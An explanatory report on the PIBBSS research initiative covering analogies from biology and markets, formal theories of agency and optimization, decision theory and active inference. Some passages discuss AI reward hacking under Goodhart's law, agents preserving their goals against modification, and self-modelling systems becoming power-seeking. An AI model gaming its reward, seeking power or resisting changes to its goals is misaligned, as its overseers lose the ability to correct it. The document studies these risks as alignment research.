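# PIBBSS research on agency, complex systems and collective intelligence

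## What natural intelligence might teach us about AI

Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) is a research initiative in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It pairs people who study brains, organisms, economies and other complex systems with AI researchers, hoping that knowledge of natural intelligence will apply to machines. By PIBBSS's own account, Nora Ammann, whose background is in political theory, complex systems and the philosophy of science, founded it in 2021 with a colleague who goes by TJ. Its first research fellowship ran in the summer of 2022. The title of the fellowship announcement, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, was PIBBSS's founding question. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, though the fellowship keeps the old name.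 By mid-2026 PIBBSS counted over 73 alumni.

How closely a piece of research is tied to PIBBSS depends on who did it and when. The programme's own output is the work fellows do during their projects, which last about three months, and the work affiliates do while they receive support, which lasts six months or more. Alignment researchers mentor the fellows, and PIBBSS lists John Wentworth, Davidad, Abram Demski and Jan Kulveit among past mentors. What mentors and staff write elsewhere shows which ideas the fellows encountered, but it is not the programme's output. Everyone else is an outsider, including some scientists the founders relied on heavily.

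### Studying systems that do not exist yet

Ammann set out the reasoning behind the initiative in 2022. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, chiefly concerns systems more advanced than any that exist. Researchers therefore can't examine these systems directly, whereas someone looking for a cure can examine the disease and someone who wants a better crop can plant a test field. Ammann called this the problem of epistemic access and sorted research strategies by how they get around it.

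Ammann pictured a territory containing every possible form of intelligent behaviour, with present machine learning occupying one patch. Researchers can tinker at the edge of that patch by experimenting on current models, watching how they fail, and hoping that some of the lessons will hold for later ones. Most AI safety research works this way. Researchers can also idealise, which means starting from a formal theory of perfect reasoning or choice and working out what an agent would do in the limit. They then don't have to assume that future AI will resemble today's, but they have little to check their conclusions against. The third strategy, which PIBBSS set out to encourage and Ammann called learning from intelligence-in-the-wild, is to study intelligent behaviour in systems that already exist in nature and society.

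Alignment researchers had done this before, though less often. A well-known worry is that training a system for one goal may produce a system that pursues another. The usual illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced people who want many things besides children.

Ammann described the strategy as a bet. It rests on the premises that intelligent behaviour is a real phenomenon we can observe in existing systems, rather than a construct of theorists, and that some of its principles hold across materials and scales, so that a finding about cells or markets can help us understand software. She did not need the parallels to be perfect. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, she allowed for principles that fit paradigm cases of intelligence well and marginal cases loosely.

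### When an analogy can bear weight

Loose parallels are easy to find, so the argument needs a way to identify the usable ones. Ammann based hers on the work of Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, who observed that many different inner mechanisms can do the same job in the same surroundings, and that we usually want to predict only a few of a system's properties. From this she drew two conditions. First, the systems being compared must be functionally equivalent, meaning that they behave alike in the respects that matter for the question, even if their mechanisms differ. Second, it must be possible to leave out the details of how each one works without losing what the question depends on.

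Simon illustrated this with electricity. Maxwell's equations describe power from a nuclear station, a coal plant or a windmill equally well, so power from one source is not an imitation of power from another, and a householder can ignore where it came from. Ammann held that intelligent behaviour is a similarly robust abstraction. This is the boldest step in her argument. Maxwell's equations justify physicists in ignoring the power station, but researchers who study intelligence have nothing comparable, so they would have to establish the robustness case by case.

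One of Ammann's examples, which concerns Goodhart's law, shows how much work that involves. The law is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. In machine learning, the typical case is a system that increases its reward, the score training uses to adjust it, through behaviour nobody wanted. Markets also optimise hard for profit, which only roughly tracks the good firms do for their customers, and Ammann asked why they don't fail completely in the same way. She contrasted them with two imaginary firms run by AI. One makes mining machines from iron it buys from the other, which uses those machines to mine the iron. Each is the other's only customer, and both grow richer without benefiting any human. Actual markets, despite their waste and manipulation, are still partly grounded in what people want.

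A machine-learning system could borrow whatever supplies that grounding only if its reward kept depending on people who can tell whether the result served them and can withhold the reward if it did not. Markets and training are equivalent at a coarse level, since both favour whatever raises a number. The comparison can probably leave out how they do so, through bankruptcy in one case and small adjustments to a network's numerical weights in the other, but it has to keep the connection between the number and people. A buyer judges a product with her own money, does so again next month, and can go to another shop. Much training lacks this connection. The reward often comes from a fixed program or from a second model that has learned from past human judgements, and neither can detect that people have stopped benefiting.

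The analogy also requires the pressures to be similar in strength. Rivals, costs and courts limit how far a firm can fool its customers, and even then advertising and monopoly do damage. A system far more persuasive than those who judge it would be less constrained. The analogy therefore raises a good design question about where in the loop a person can still refuse, but it doesn't assure us that the answer from economics will work.

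### Cells that build bodies

Ammann also wanted to show that the programme could be more than philosophy, so she pointed to an outsider, the biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University. Levin treats the building and repair of a body as a problem that cells solve together. The cells move through a space of possible anatomies towards a goal, the finished body plan. The body plan counts as a goal because cells reach the same shape by other routes when something blocks the usual one.

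Pezzulo and Levin (2026) make a current version of this case, also from outside PIBBSS, in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. They start from a definition of intelligence they credit to William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", and support it with experiments. Normally, eight to ten cells together form the wall of a newt's kidney tubule. When experimenters give the cells extra copies of the genome, the cells grow larger and fewer of them build the same tube. If the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the hollow tube, using a different molecular mechanism. Flatworms in a barium solution lose their heads, then grow new ones that tolerate barium, after changes in only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. Tadpoles with eyes on their tails, connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, pass tests of visual learning.

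The newt result is one of the clearest cases of functional equivalence in biology. Two mechanisms produce the same outcome, which an observer who knew only the target shape could have predicted. The result supports Ammann's first premise by showing that something worth calling problem-solving happens in places where few AI researchers would have looked. It gives less support to the second premise, because both mechanisms belong to the same animal and so share a genome and an evolutionary past.

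The main difficulty with learning from nature is that all organisms descend from common ancestors and must feed themselves, repair themselves with unreliable parts and reproduce before they die. A regularity found in every one of them might be a principle of intelligence or only a principle of staying alive. Economies and institutions add little variety to the sample, since they consist of people. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that organisms evolved under pressure to sustain themselves on limited resources, whereas engineers specify an AI system's architecture and choose its training data.

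Pezzulo and Levin speculate that very different systems may converge on similar solutions because the problems themselves leave few good ones. Eyes evolved many times in separate lineages, and artificial networks with different designs, trained on different sorts of data, seem to develop similar internal representations. Pezzulo and Levin also note that the networks may be similar because they share training data or architecture. Trained networks make the convergence idea testable in a way that comparisons among animals do not, because they are a second sample of capable systems with a separate history. But people designed these networks and trained them on human data, so similarities among them are weaker evidence than similarities between a network and an animal, which has not learned from human writing.

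Even if the biological case is right, it may not help with safety. Pezzulo and Levin want more capable machines, and Levin's laboratory has research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work in bio-inspired AI. They distil five design principles from living things:

- autonomy from the start
- growth by assembling parts that are themselves active
- constant rebuilding
- making use of physical constraints
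- signalling throughout the system, so that goals of the whole can steer the parts

The first of these would have engineers build AI that generates and maintains its own goals. Pezzulo and Levin note that this raises ethical considerations; to an alignment researcher, it is close to a description of the danger. Their account of failure may be more useful. They interpret cancer as cells dropping out of the body's signalling network and returning to the aims of a single cell, survival and reproduction. They suggest that machines have not yet had an equivalent failure because engineers give the components very little autonomy, and that could change.

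### What happened when people tried it

Neuroscience comes closest to a direct test of the second premise, because brains look more like artificial neural networks than other natural systems do. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained network, faces a problem that neuroscientists know well. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey from outside PIBBSS, argues that brains and networks are both enormous systems built for performance rather than legibility, and that many tools for studying brains are highly relevant to networks.

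A fellow who spent the summer of 2023 on such questions was more guarded. In an anonymous survey answer, quoted in Ammann and co-organiser Dušan Nešić's review of that year's fellowship (Nora and Dusan, *Retrospective*), the fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one", and that some might not translate into anything useful. The fellow also said that certain regularities of biological networks might exist in artificial ones, that a general theory might connect the two, and that one neuroscientific approach, which studies the geometric patterns formed by the activity of many neurons at once, was worth keeping alongside others. This is one person's impression, given without data, but it distinguishes shared principles from shared methods. A principle may hold for both brains and artificial networks even if tools designed around the limits of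 recording from brains are of little use on a network whose every value can be inspected.

Ammann anticipated cases like this. She argued that failed analogies are also informative, because a parallel fails where a feature depends on the material, and the aim was to find out how much of intelligence depends on its material. This is a fair reply, but if both successful and failed parallels count in the strategy's favor, no result can count against it. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating beforehand which features they expect to carry over and which they do not. Ammann asked for something close to this when she warned that an analogy can only begin an investigation, and that intuitions must eventually be tested by experiment or treated formally.

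### From organisms to trained networks

PIBBSS has since moved in that direction. Its 2023 cohort had 18 fellows, and Nora and Dusan reported that most of them studied natural and biological systems rather than social ones. The organisers still thought they could learn from social systems, but they had made more progress with neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and people who work on dynamical systems. Aysja Johnson asked whether organisms favour certain concepts because those concepts take less energy to use. Urte Laukaityte applied Levin's "cognitive light cone", the span of space and time over which a system can pursue goals, to memory in artificial systems. Others worked on naturalized accounts of agency, which explain agents as physical systems, or compared army ants with groups of AI models. Work on social systems had successes too, including a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor,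 to make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks.

PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 fellowship lists more engagement with present-day machine-learning systems among the changes from 2023. The project lists support this, though the difference is one of degree. At least five of the 18 fellows in 2023 worked with language models. In 2024, about half of the twelve worked with them or on tools for interpreting them. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. He found that the features occur together in heavily skewed patterns, although a user of the tool might assume that they fire independently. Aron Vallinder applied an idea from the study of human societies by testing whether cooperation evolves culturally among language models.

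PIBBSS had by then explained the change in a 2024 funding appeal. It wanted a science of AI that could predict a system's behaviour precisely, and said the theory behind it must pass empirical tests. Like the theorists, it thought safety needs new concepts, but it expected experiments on current models to help produce them. It also liked fast feedback, as the experimenters did, but complained that interpretability researchers did too little to check that their findings weren't spurious. Its main example was work by Adam Shai and colleagues that looked inside transformers, the networks behind modern language models, for the geometry of their beliefs about hidden states. In Ammann's terms this is tinkering, guided by theory from outside machine learning.

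Ryan Kidd of MATS, another training programme for AI safety researchers, donated in response to PIBBSS's appeal but warned against a turn from speculative basic research towards mainstream interpretability. He wrote that the field needed a home for odd ideas and that PIBBSS should "embrace the weird".

Later developments bear out half of his worry. Most of the evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from calls for applicants and research agendas, which show what the organisation wanted more than what its fellows finished. The fellowship stayed broad. In 2025 PIBBSS added a track for up to six fellows on cooperation among AI systems, funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, and in 2026 it was still inviting ecologists, linguists and political theorists to apply. The in-house research did turn to interpretability, but to a kind that comes from physics and that few would call mainstream. In *Opportunity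 Space*, Greenspan (2025) proposed on behalf of PIBBSS to bring renormalisation into AI safety, and her *Renormalization Roadmap* set out plans to hire affiliates to work on it. PrincInt later advertised two-year research posts in Toronto, shared with the Fields Institute, on the mathematics of interpretability.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), half of whose twelve authors are PrincInt researchers, sets out an agenda that draws on renormalisation, the methods physicists use to work out how a description of a system changes with the scale at which they view it. At each step, they average over the finest details, then adjust the remaining quantities so that the coarser description still predicts the right large-scale measurements. Repeating the step shows how the strength of each interaction, g, changes with the scale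 μ, a rate that physicists write as β(g) = ∂g/∂ ln μ. They call interactions that grow as the description gets coarser "relevant" and those that shrink "irrelevant", and they can leave out the irrelevant ones while keeping track of the error.

Greenspan and colleagues see hints of something similar in neural networks. When researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder, a single feature for "scientist" splits into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, much as things that look identical at low resolution become distinguishable at higher resolution. At present the user chooses the autoencoder's resolution, which may not match any scale at which the network organises information. The agenda is to find those scales and then establish when fine detail can safely be ignored.

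This work addresses the weakest point of the 2022 argument. Ammann's second condition for a usable analogy was an abstraction that drops detail without losing what matters, but she had to rely on judgement to tell when she had found one. If renormalisation worked for neural networks, researchers could calculate this instead. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the physicists' strict sense. They also expect the right notion of scale, if there is a single one, to be a combination of several that researchers can now track, and nobody has yet worked out which.

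## What makes a physical system an agent

A physicist could describe a robot, a bacterium or a falling stone entirely in terms of particles, without mentioning goals. Yet talk of goals helps people predict what some of these systems will do, but not others. Several fellows in the first two cohorts tried to explain what distinguishes the two kinds of system, in projects that PIBBSS filed under "naturalized theories of agency" and decision theory, the study of how agents choose.

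### A rock with preferences

Economists and philosophers usually define a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. The agent scores each available act by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, then picks the act with the highest score. Representation theorems support this definition by showing that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising some utility function.

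The definition excludes very little. Suppose a rock's strongest preference is to stay where it is, or to roll if something bumps it. Everything the rock does then maximises its expected utility. An observer can describe many systems as maximising expected utility by choosing their utilities and beliefs after seeing how they behave. Two fellows, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, took up this problem in August 2022 with the alignment researchers Ramana Kumar and Abram Demski. The problem matters for safety because people who warn about a powerful AI with the wrong goals assume that we can infer something about where the world will end up from those goals.

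Part of the trouble is that the rock has no independent scale of value. If someone pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, then another dollar to swap back, either she is irrational, or she has no utility function over fruit, or she doesn't value having more money. This test doesn't work on the rock because it can't trade money for anything.

### Basins and targets

Herrmann and his co-authors turned to an essay Alex Flint had written before PIBBSS existed. Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. His simplest example is a computer finding the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone changes the guess to another reasonable number halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. Billiard balls,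 by contrast, come to rest somewhere else if someone nudges one while they are moving.

Optimization in this sense comes in degrees. Flint called a system more robust if it can absorb more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many starting points, but a barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball down can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together are more robust than the ball alone. A rock resting on a beach is not an optimizing system, because its target is no smaller than the set of places it could start from. If someone moves it, it stays in the new place.

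That exclusion also rules out some systems we would want to include. A reader of Flint's essay imagined a highly capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set in a particular position, and stops caring once anyone disturbs it. The AI's target and basin are identical, like the rock's, even though it might go to great lengths to keep people away from the board.

### Probabilities over whole histories

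Flint required the target to be small, but a set of configurations has no built-in measure of size. Herrmann and his co-authors proposed measuring size by probability, so that a small target is an unlikely one. Their proposal is close to an older definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who measured an optimizer's power by how improbable its results would have been without it.

They assigned the probabilities to trajectories, which are complete histories of the system. Let C be the set of configurations, where a configuration is the arrangement of everything in the system at one moment. If time moves in steps, a trajectory consists of one configuration for each step, and the set of all trajectories, Ω, is C × C × C × ..., with one copy of C per step. A probability measure P then gives a number to sets of trajectories, such as all those in which a Rubik's cube is solved by the tenth move. To ask how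 likely a configuration is, one has to specify when, for example by asking how likely the system is to pass through it during a given period. Most trajectories in Ω are physically absurd, but P can assign them zero probability. For continuous time, they kept only continuous trajectories, because otherwise some important sets would have no defined probability.

They then assigned utilities to trajectories too. To value a set of trajectories they borrowed from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory treats acts and outcomes alike as propositions. Here a proposition is a set of trajectories. If a proposition p divides into separate ways of coming true, p₁ to pₙ, its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by how likely each one is given p:

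Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

If a fair die has landed on an even number and the value is the number showing, then two, four and six each have a probability of one third, and the desirability is (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4. The published formula mistakenly uses P(p | pᵢ) instead of P(pᵢ | p). A die showing two, four or six is certain to be even, so each of those weights would be one and the desirability would be 12, twice the highest face. A commenter pointed out the error, which does not affect the construction.

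Maximising expected utility now means choosing the most desirable act, and the researchers proposed three possibilities for what an act is. The agent might choose, at certain moments, which set of trajectories comes true. It might choose the dynamics, the rules by which the system moves. Or it might be part of the system, in which case its own construction limits where the system can start. The researchers hoped to prove that an expected-utility maximiser forms a more robust optimizing system as it gains more available acts. The rock would then no longer be a problem case, since it has only one available act. They did not reach a proof, and one would need some restriction on the utilities, because an agent that valued variety for its own sake might use every extra act to avoid settling anywhere.

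### Small according to whom?

Measuring a target's size by its probability creates a puzzle, which the authors raised themselves. Suppose a ball has a 0.01 chance of ending up in a certain hole if left alone, and a 0.95 chance if a robot is pushing it there. The target is small for someone who doesn't know about the robot, but takes up nearly all the probability for someone who does. The robot therefore seems to count as an optimizer only for people who don't know it is there.

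One commenter suggested measuring the target by its probability with no agent, or with an agent acting at random. That probability is 0.01, so the target stays small. The authors agreed that this works when the robot's presence is uncertain. An observer who thinks there is an even chance of a robot gives the hole a probability of 0.48 overall, and can already compare the probabilities with and without the robot. But they replied that if the robot is definitely there, it can be hard to say what "without it" means. Someone could remove the robot, switch it off where it stands or run its motors at random, and the ball might behave differently each time.

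This is less of a problem for an engineer. She can take the switched-off robot as her baseline, run the trial many times and report that switching it on raises the figure from 0.01 to 0.95. Her result depends on that baseline, but another laboratory can check it because she has stated which baseline she used.

Another commenter proposed entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. A strong optimizer would leave little uncertainty about the final state. The authors answered that in continuous spaces, differential entropy, the usual version, depends on the coordinates. If a ball is equally likely to be anywhere along half a metre, its entropy is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Measured in centimetres, the same half-metre gives ln 50, or about 3.91. Relative entropy avoids this problem, but someone has to choose a reference measure. An entropy measure would also rate the rock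 as a strong optimizer, because its final position is predictable.

Herrmann and his co-authors concluded that optimization is relative to an observer's model, since the configurations, the probabilities and the target are all part of that model. They accepted this, and it helped with an objection from Adam Gleave, another of Flint's readers. Gleave objected that anyone can make a system look like a powerful optimizer by adding dummy variables that reset to zero at every step. These enlarge the basin while the target stays the same size. If the configurations are the ones a real observer considers possible, nobody has a reason to add the dummy variables.

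Under their position, a claim that a system has a goal can still be wrong. Yudkowsky gave the example of a passenger who cannot predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will get there, even if a road is blocked. That prediction comes from crediting the friend with a goal, and it could have failed, whereas saying that a rock wants to sit still adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity and friction.

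Outside PIBBSS, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) have since taken the point further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, where they argued that each of four standard conditions for agency depends on a prior choice by the observer. An agent needs a boundary, but we can draw a person's boundary with or without the stick they are holding. It must be the source of its actions, but a causal analysis can give different answers depending on which variables it includes (they cite a 2023 paper that Kumar co-wrote). It must have a goal, but even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so. It must also adapt, but a fixed rule for responding to inputs looks adaptive if we watch the responses and rigid if we look at the rule.

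In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that if this is right, agency is no longer an objective feature of a system. They instead classify systems by their internal workings. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules in response to what has happened. Only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to the class doesn't guarantee agency.

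Abel and colleagues' own examples show how hard it is to classify a system independently of the observer. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but bang-bang control is on/off control. The class changes when a modeller includes the device's memory of whether the heat is already on. The line between Class II and Class III also depends on the modeller's choices. If we count an adaptive system's changing rules as part of its memory, with a fixed higher-level rule governing how they change, it becomes a Class II system with a larger memory. A science can still use quantities that depend on a frame, as physics does with velocity. But physicists have exact rules for converting velocity from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues leave even the mathematical definition of a frame to future work.

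### What biologists mean by an agent

Biologists have argued about agency for decades. In 2023, Ammann summarised for alignment researchers a short paper by Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology who works outside PIBBSS. The paper distinguishes two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some biologists believe that organisms really have the attributes of agents, and that this sets them apart from organs or species. Others find it useful to treat organisms as if they were agents. They might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she doesn't want to waste resources on it, as shorthand for an explanation in terms of natural selection.

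Okasha also found four meanings of the word:

- A minimal agent does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. A rat that moves its paw towards a lever qualifies, but not if a scientist moves the paw.
- An intelligent agent, in the sense used in AI, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response.
- A rational agent, in the economist's sense, chooses consistently enough that it behaves as if maximising a utility.
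- An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

Thermostats count as intelligent agents on this list, as do virtually all organisms and many of their parts, including cells like those Levin studies. A bacterium swimming towards oxygen isn't an intentional agent, because its movement can be explained without supposing that it has beliefs about where the oxygen is. Okasha thought that none of the four captures the autonomy that seems to distinguish a whole organism from its organs. Ammann added that the four may also miss the pursuit of distant goals through long chains of consequences, which is what worries alignment researchers.

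The concept's usefulness to biology is disputed. Gardner (2019), responding to an earlier book by Okasha, argued that usefulness justifies a scientific concept better than philosophical tidiness does, and that the interesting question is whether thinking of organisms as agents leads to hypotheses biologists can test. This standard is close to the one Herrmann and his co-authors set for expected utility. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the claim that agency explains things mechanisms and natural selection cannot is theoretically unsound. Their criticism applies more to the first of Okasha's two motives than to the second, since the as-if version was always meant as a way of thinking about natural selection.

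Aysja Johnson studied whether organisms favour concepts that take less energy, building on the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a few summary quantities carry most of the information about a system that matters at a distance, so many kinds of mind will learn the same ones. For a gas, these include temperature and pressure. Johnson argued that these natural abstractions also take less energy to use, measured for instance in ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. A bacterium can get most of the information it needs from the local concentration of sugar, and would starve long before it could track every nearby sugar molecule.

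This bears on the disagreement over frames. If limited energy drives very different observers to track the same few variables, they will tend to divide the world into similar parts, and a system that is an agent relative to one observer will usually be an agent relative to the others. This depends largely on how much an organism's needs affect which variables take the least energy to track. The argument also applies unevenly to machines. A thermostat tracks temperature because its designer chose that variable, and a language model doesn't run short of energy when it computes something wasteful, though limits on its size and training may have a similar effect. Measuring how much energy real cells use for different abstractions would give the idea a firmer empirical basis.

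### Systems that see themselves as agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can predict behavior by applying the laws of physics, by assuming that a device will work as its designer intended, or by attributing beliefs and desires to a system and expecting it to act sensibly on them. He called the third approach the intentional stance. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett thought that beliefs are perfectly objective, but that only someone who adopts this stance and finds that it works can see them.

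George Deane and Giles Howdle, also fellows in 2023, asked what happens when a system takes the intentional stance towards itself, which they called auto-intentional agency. Such a system does some of the interpreting that would otherwise be left to an outside observer. Observers may disagree about whether a rock has goals, but whether a machine contains and uses a model of itself as having goals is a question about the machine. Nora and Dusan describe the project as exploring the case that such a system learns to plan effectively by representing itself this way, and becomes power-seeking.

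A plan that begins today depends on what the planner does next week, but the planner cannot work out every move in advance. It can predict its own behaviour with little computation by assuming that its future self will still want the same thing, much as the passenger predicts what the driver will do. It can then start tasks that are worthwhile only if it finishes them. According to the programme for that year's symposium, PIBBSS (2023), Deane connected the emergence of this kind of agency with allostasis, the way a body prepares for needs before they arise. Allostasis also matters in active inference, a rival account of agents.

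A self-model is neither necessary nor sufficient for power-seeking. A system that expects to have goals later, without knowing exactly what they will require, has a reason to collect things that serve almost any goal, such as money, computing power and freedom from interference. It can do this without a self-model, just as a chess program chooses positions that keep its options open without representing itself as a player. And a system with a self-model could represent itself as wanting only to finish a small job and then stop. Deane and Howdle's idea does suggest a possible warning sign. Researchers could look for a self-model inside a network, disrupt it and see whether long-range planning gets worse while other abilities survive.

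The accounts lead to different conclusions when we apply them to particular systems. The language-model agent here is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.

| Account | Rock at rest | Thermostat | Bacterium | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises some expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimizing system (Flint) | No | Yes, with its heater and room | Yes, where it can reach food | Yes, where it recovers from setbacks |
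| Intelligent agent (Okasha) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional agent (Okasha) | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Passes the Class III test (Kagan and colleagues) | No | No | Probably | Depends on what counts as its rules |
| Auto-intentional agent (Deane and Howdle) | No | No | Almost certainly not | Open |

The bacterium probably reaches Class III because it adjusts how sensitive its receptors are based on recent conditions. The language-model agent is harder to classify. Suppose a user tells it to make a program pass its tests. If someone undoes one of its edits, it sees the test fail and repairs the damage, so it has a wide basin. If someone changes a line of its instructions, it pursues a different target just as persistently. Flint called this property retargetability, and a ball in a valley lacks it. The agent's network weights usually stay fixed while it works, which suggests Class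 II, but the notes it writes to itself can change how it handles everything that follows. It may talk fluently about what it wants when asked, but it learned to talk from people, so this is poor evidence that a self-model guides its plans.

### Agents that change how they decide

A system that can model itself may also be able to alter itself, including its goals. The argument that such a system would preserve its goals goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Steve Omohundro, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now, and a future self with different goals would usually serve the present ones badly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formalised this argument, which holds only if the agent evaluates the future by its current utility function, can predict how changing itself would affect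 its later behaviour, and has no goal that itself favours the change.

Cecilia Wood, a 2023 fellow, studied agents that can rewrite either their utility function or their way of deciding. She found this setting broader than the standard framework of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which consistent preferences over gambles amount to maximising expected utility. She wanted to know whether milder kinds of optimisation would last in such agents. One such kind is the quantiliser, which picks at random from the better options in some trusted range instead of always taking the best. The risk that mild optimisation won't last is clearest with a satisficer, an agent that accepts anything good enough. A satisficer that requires an expected utility of 10 will build another satisficer, but *Reflective stability* points out that it may equally approve of building a maximiser, since a machine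 that expects to reach 100 also meets the requirement.

Nora and Dusan quote an anonymous mentor who said that a fellow had proved that weak reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency, and had found necessary and sufficient conditions for a strong form of reflective stability. The fellow isn't named, but the subject matches Wood's. Roughly, reflective stability means that an agent would not choose to change how it decides, and dynamic consistency means that it carries out the plans it made earlier. If the two are equivalent, a designer who wants a mild optimizer to stay mild has to check that it will carry out its earlier plans.

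Martín Soto worked with Demski on a case where ordinary agents do regret them. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, you may pay $100 and get nothing back. On tails, you receive $1,000 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450. Once you have seen heads, paying loses you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it still chooses by the probabilities it held before the toss.

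Soto looked for an algorithm that could do this when the uncertainty is mathematical, such as when the outcome depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even rather than on a coin flip. The algorithm he and Demski found had many of the properties they wanted but lacked some important ones. They came to see the obstacle as a trade-off, because learning the digit may help an agent in many other situations but destroys the bargain between the agent who would find it even and the one who would find it odd. Agents that refuse to learn can also crash in a game of chicken, since each may commit to driving straight before finding out anything about the other. Soto did not expect greater intelligence to remove the difficulty, because what an agent should avoid learning depends on how other agents, possibly just as complicated, will reason about it.

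## Active inference and the tracking of beliefs

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference, a theory that describes both what an agent believes and what it wants as predictions. Most accounts of agency treat the two as separate. In 2023 PIBBSS listed active inference, along with artificial life, critical social theory and others, among the fields whose exchange of ideas with alignment it had been testing. It has not adopted the theory as a doctrine. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who has mentored PIBBSS fellows, argues that the theory is useful. He leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, where Ammann has also worked.

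### The free energy of a belief

An animal that can't see behind a bush has to infer whether there is food there. Call the hidden state s and the observation, such as a smell, o. Active inference assumes that the animal has a generative model, p(o,s), which gives the probability of each combination of state and observation, and a current belief about the state, q(s). Variational free energy scores that belief:

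F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here E_q means the average over states, weighted by the belief. Since p(o,s) = p(s|o) × p(o), the formula splits in two, as Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, show:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the animal's belief and the exact posterior, which is the belief Bayes' rule would give. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. The remaining term, −ln p(o), is called surprise and is large when the model assigns the observation a low probability. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise.

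Suppose food is equally likely to be present or absent, and the animal notices a smell that occurs with probability 0.8 when there is food and 0.2 when there isn't. The probability of smell and food together is 0.4, and of smell without food 0.1. If the animal ignores the smell and keeps its belief at 0.5, F is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.92. At the correct belief, 0.8, F falls to about 0.69. If the animal is overconfident and becomes certain that there is food, F is exactly as high as when it ignores the smell.

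With two states, the animal might as well use Bayes' rule directly. Bayes' rule becomes impractical with millions of states, because the animal would have to add up the probability of the smell over every one of them. Calculating F requires only the animal's belief and model, so the animal can use F to improve its belief step by step without calculating the exact answer.

Friston's free energy principle extends this idea well beyond brains. Anything that persists has to stay within a limited range of conditions. A living fish is nearly always in water, so being on land is improbable for it and, in this technical sense, surprising. According to the principle, we can describe any system that persists as if it were minimising F.

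### Acting to make a prediction come true

In the example, no change of belief can bring F below 0.69, because the remainder is surprise, which depends on what the animal observes. The animal has to act to change what it observes. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 AXRP interview, Kulveit describes predicting that he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. If his hand is empty, he can correct the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup.

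A cold animal could also correct its error by learning to expect to be cold. In the theory, "fixed priors" prevent this. These are expectations, such as one about body temperature, that evolution has set and experience doesn't revise. Kulveit thinks more complicated wants develop from them. For example, someone who has learned that he wears a jacket in cold weather predicts that he will be wearing one outside, so he picks it up on his way out.

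Planning needs another quantity, since future observations aren't available yet. The agent scores each plan u by its expected free energy and favours plans with low scores. In the form given in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), this is risk plus ambiguity:

G(u) = D_KL[Q(o|u) ‖ P(o|c)] + E_Q[H(P(o|s))]

Risk is the KL divergence between the distribution of observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan, Q(o|u), and the distribution it prefers, P(o|c). The preferences are a probability distribution, as if the agent expected to get what it wants. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about the observation, on average, if it knew the state.

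Suppose the animal can sniff at either of two bushes, each with an even chance of food. The smell is as reliable as before at the sheltered bush, but wind scrambles it at the other, so the animal has an even chance of smelling food there whether or not any is present. It predicts the same observations at both bushes, so the risk is the same. The ambiguity is about 0.50 at the sheltered bush and 0.69 at the windy one, so the animal goes to the sheltered bush. The difference, 0.19, is how much it can expect to learn about the food by sniffing there, which is why the formula produces curiosity without a separate bonus for exploring.

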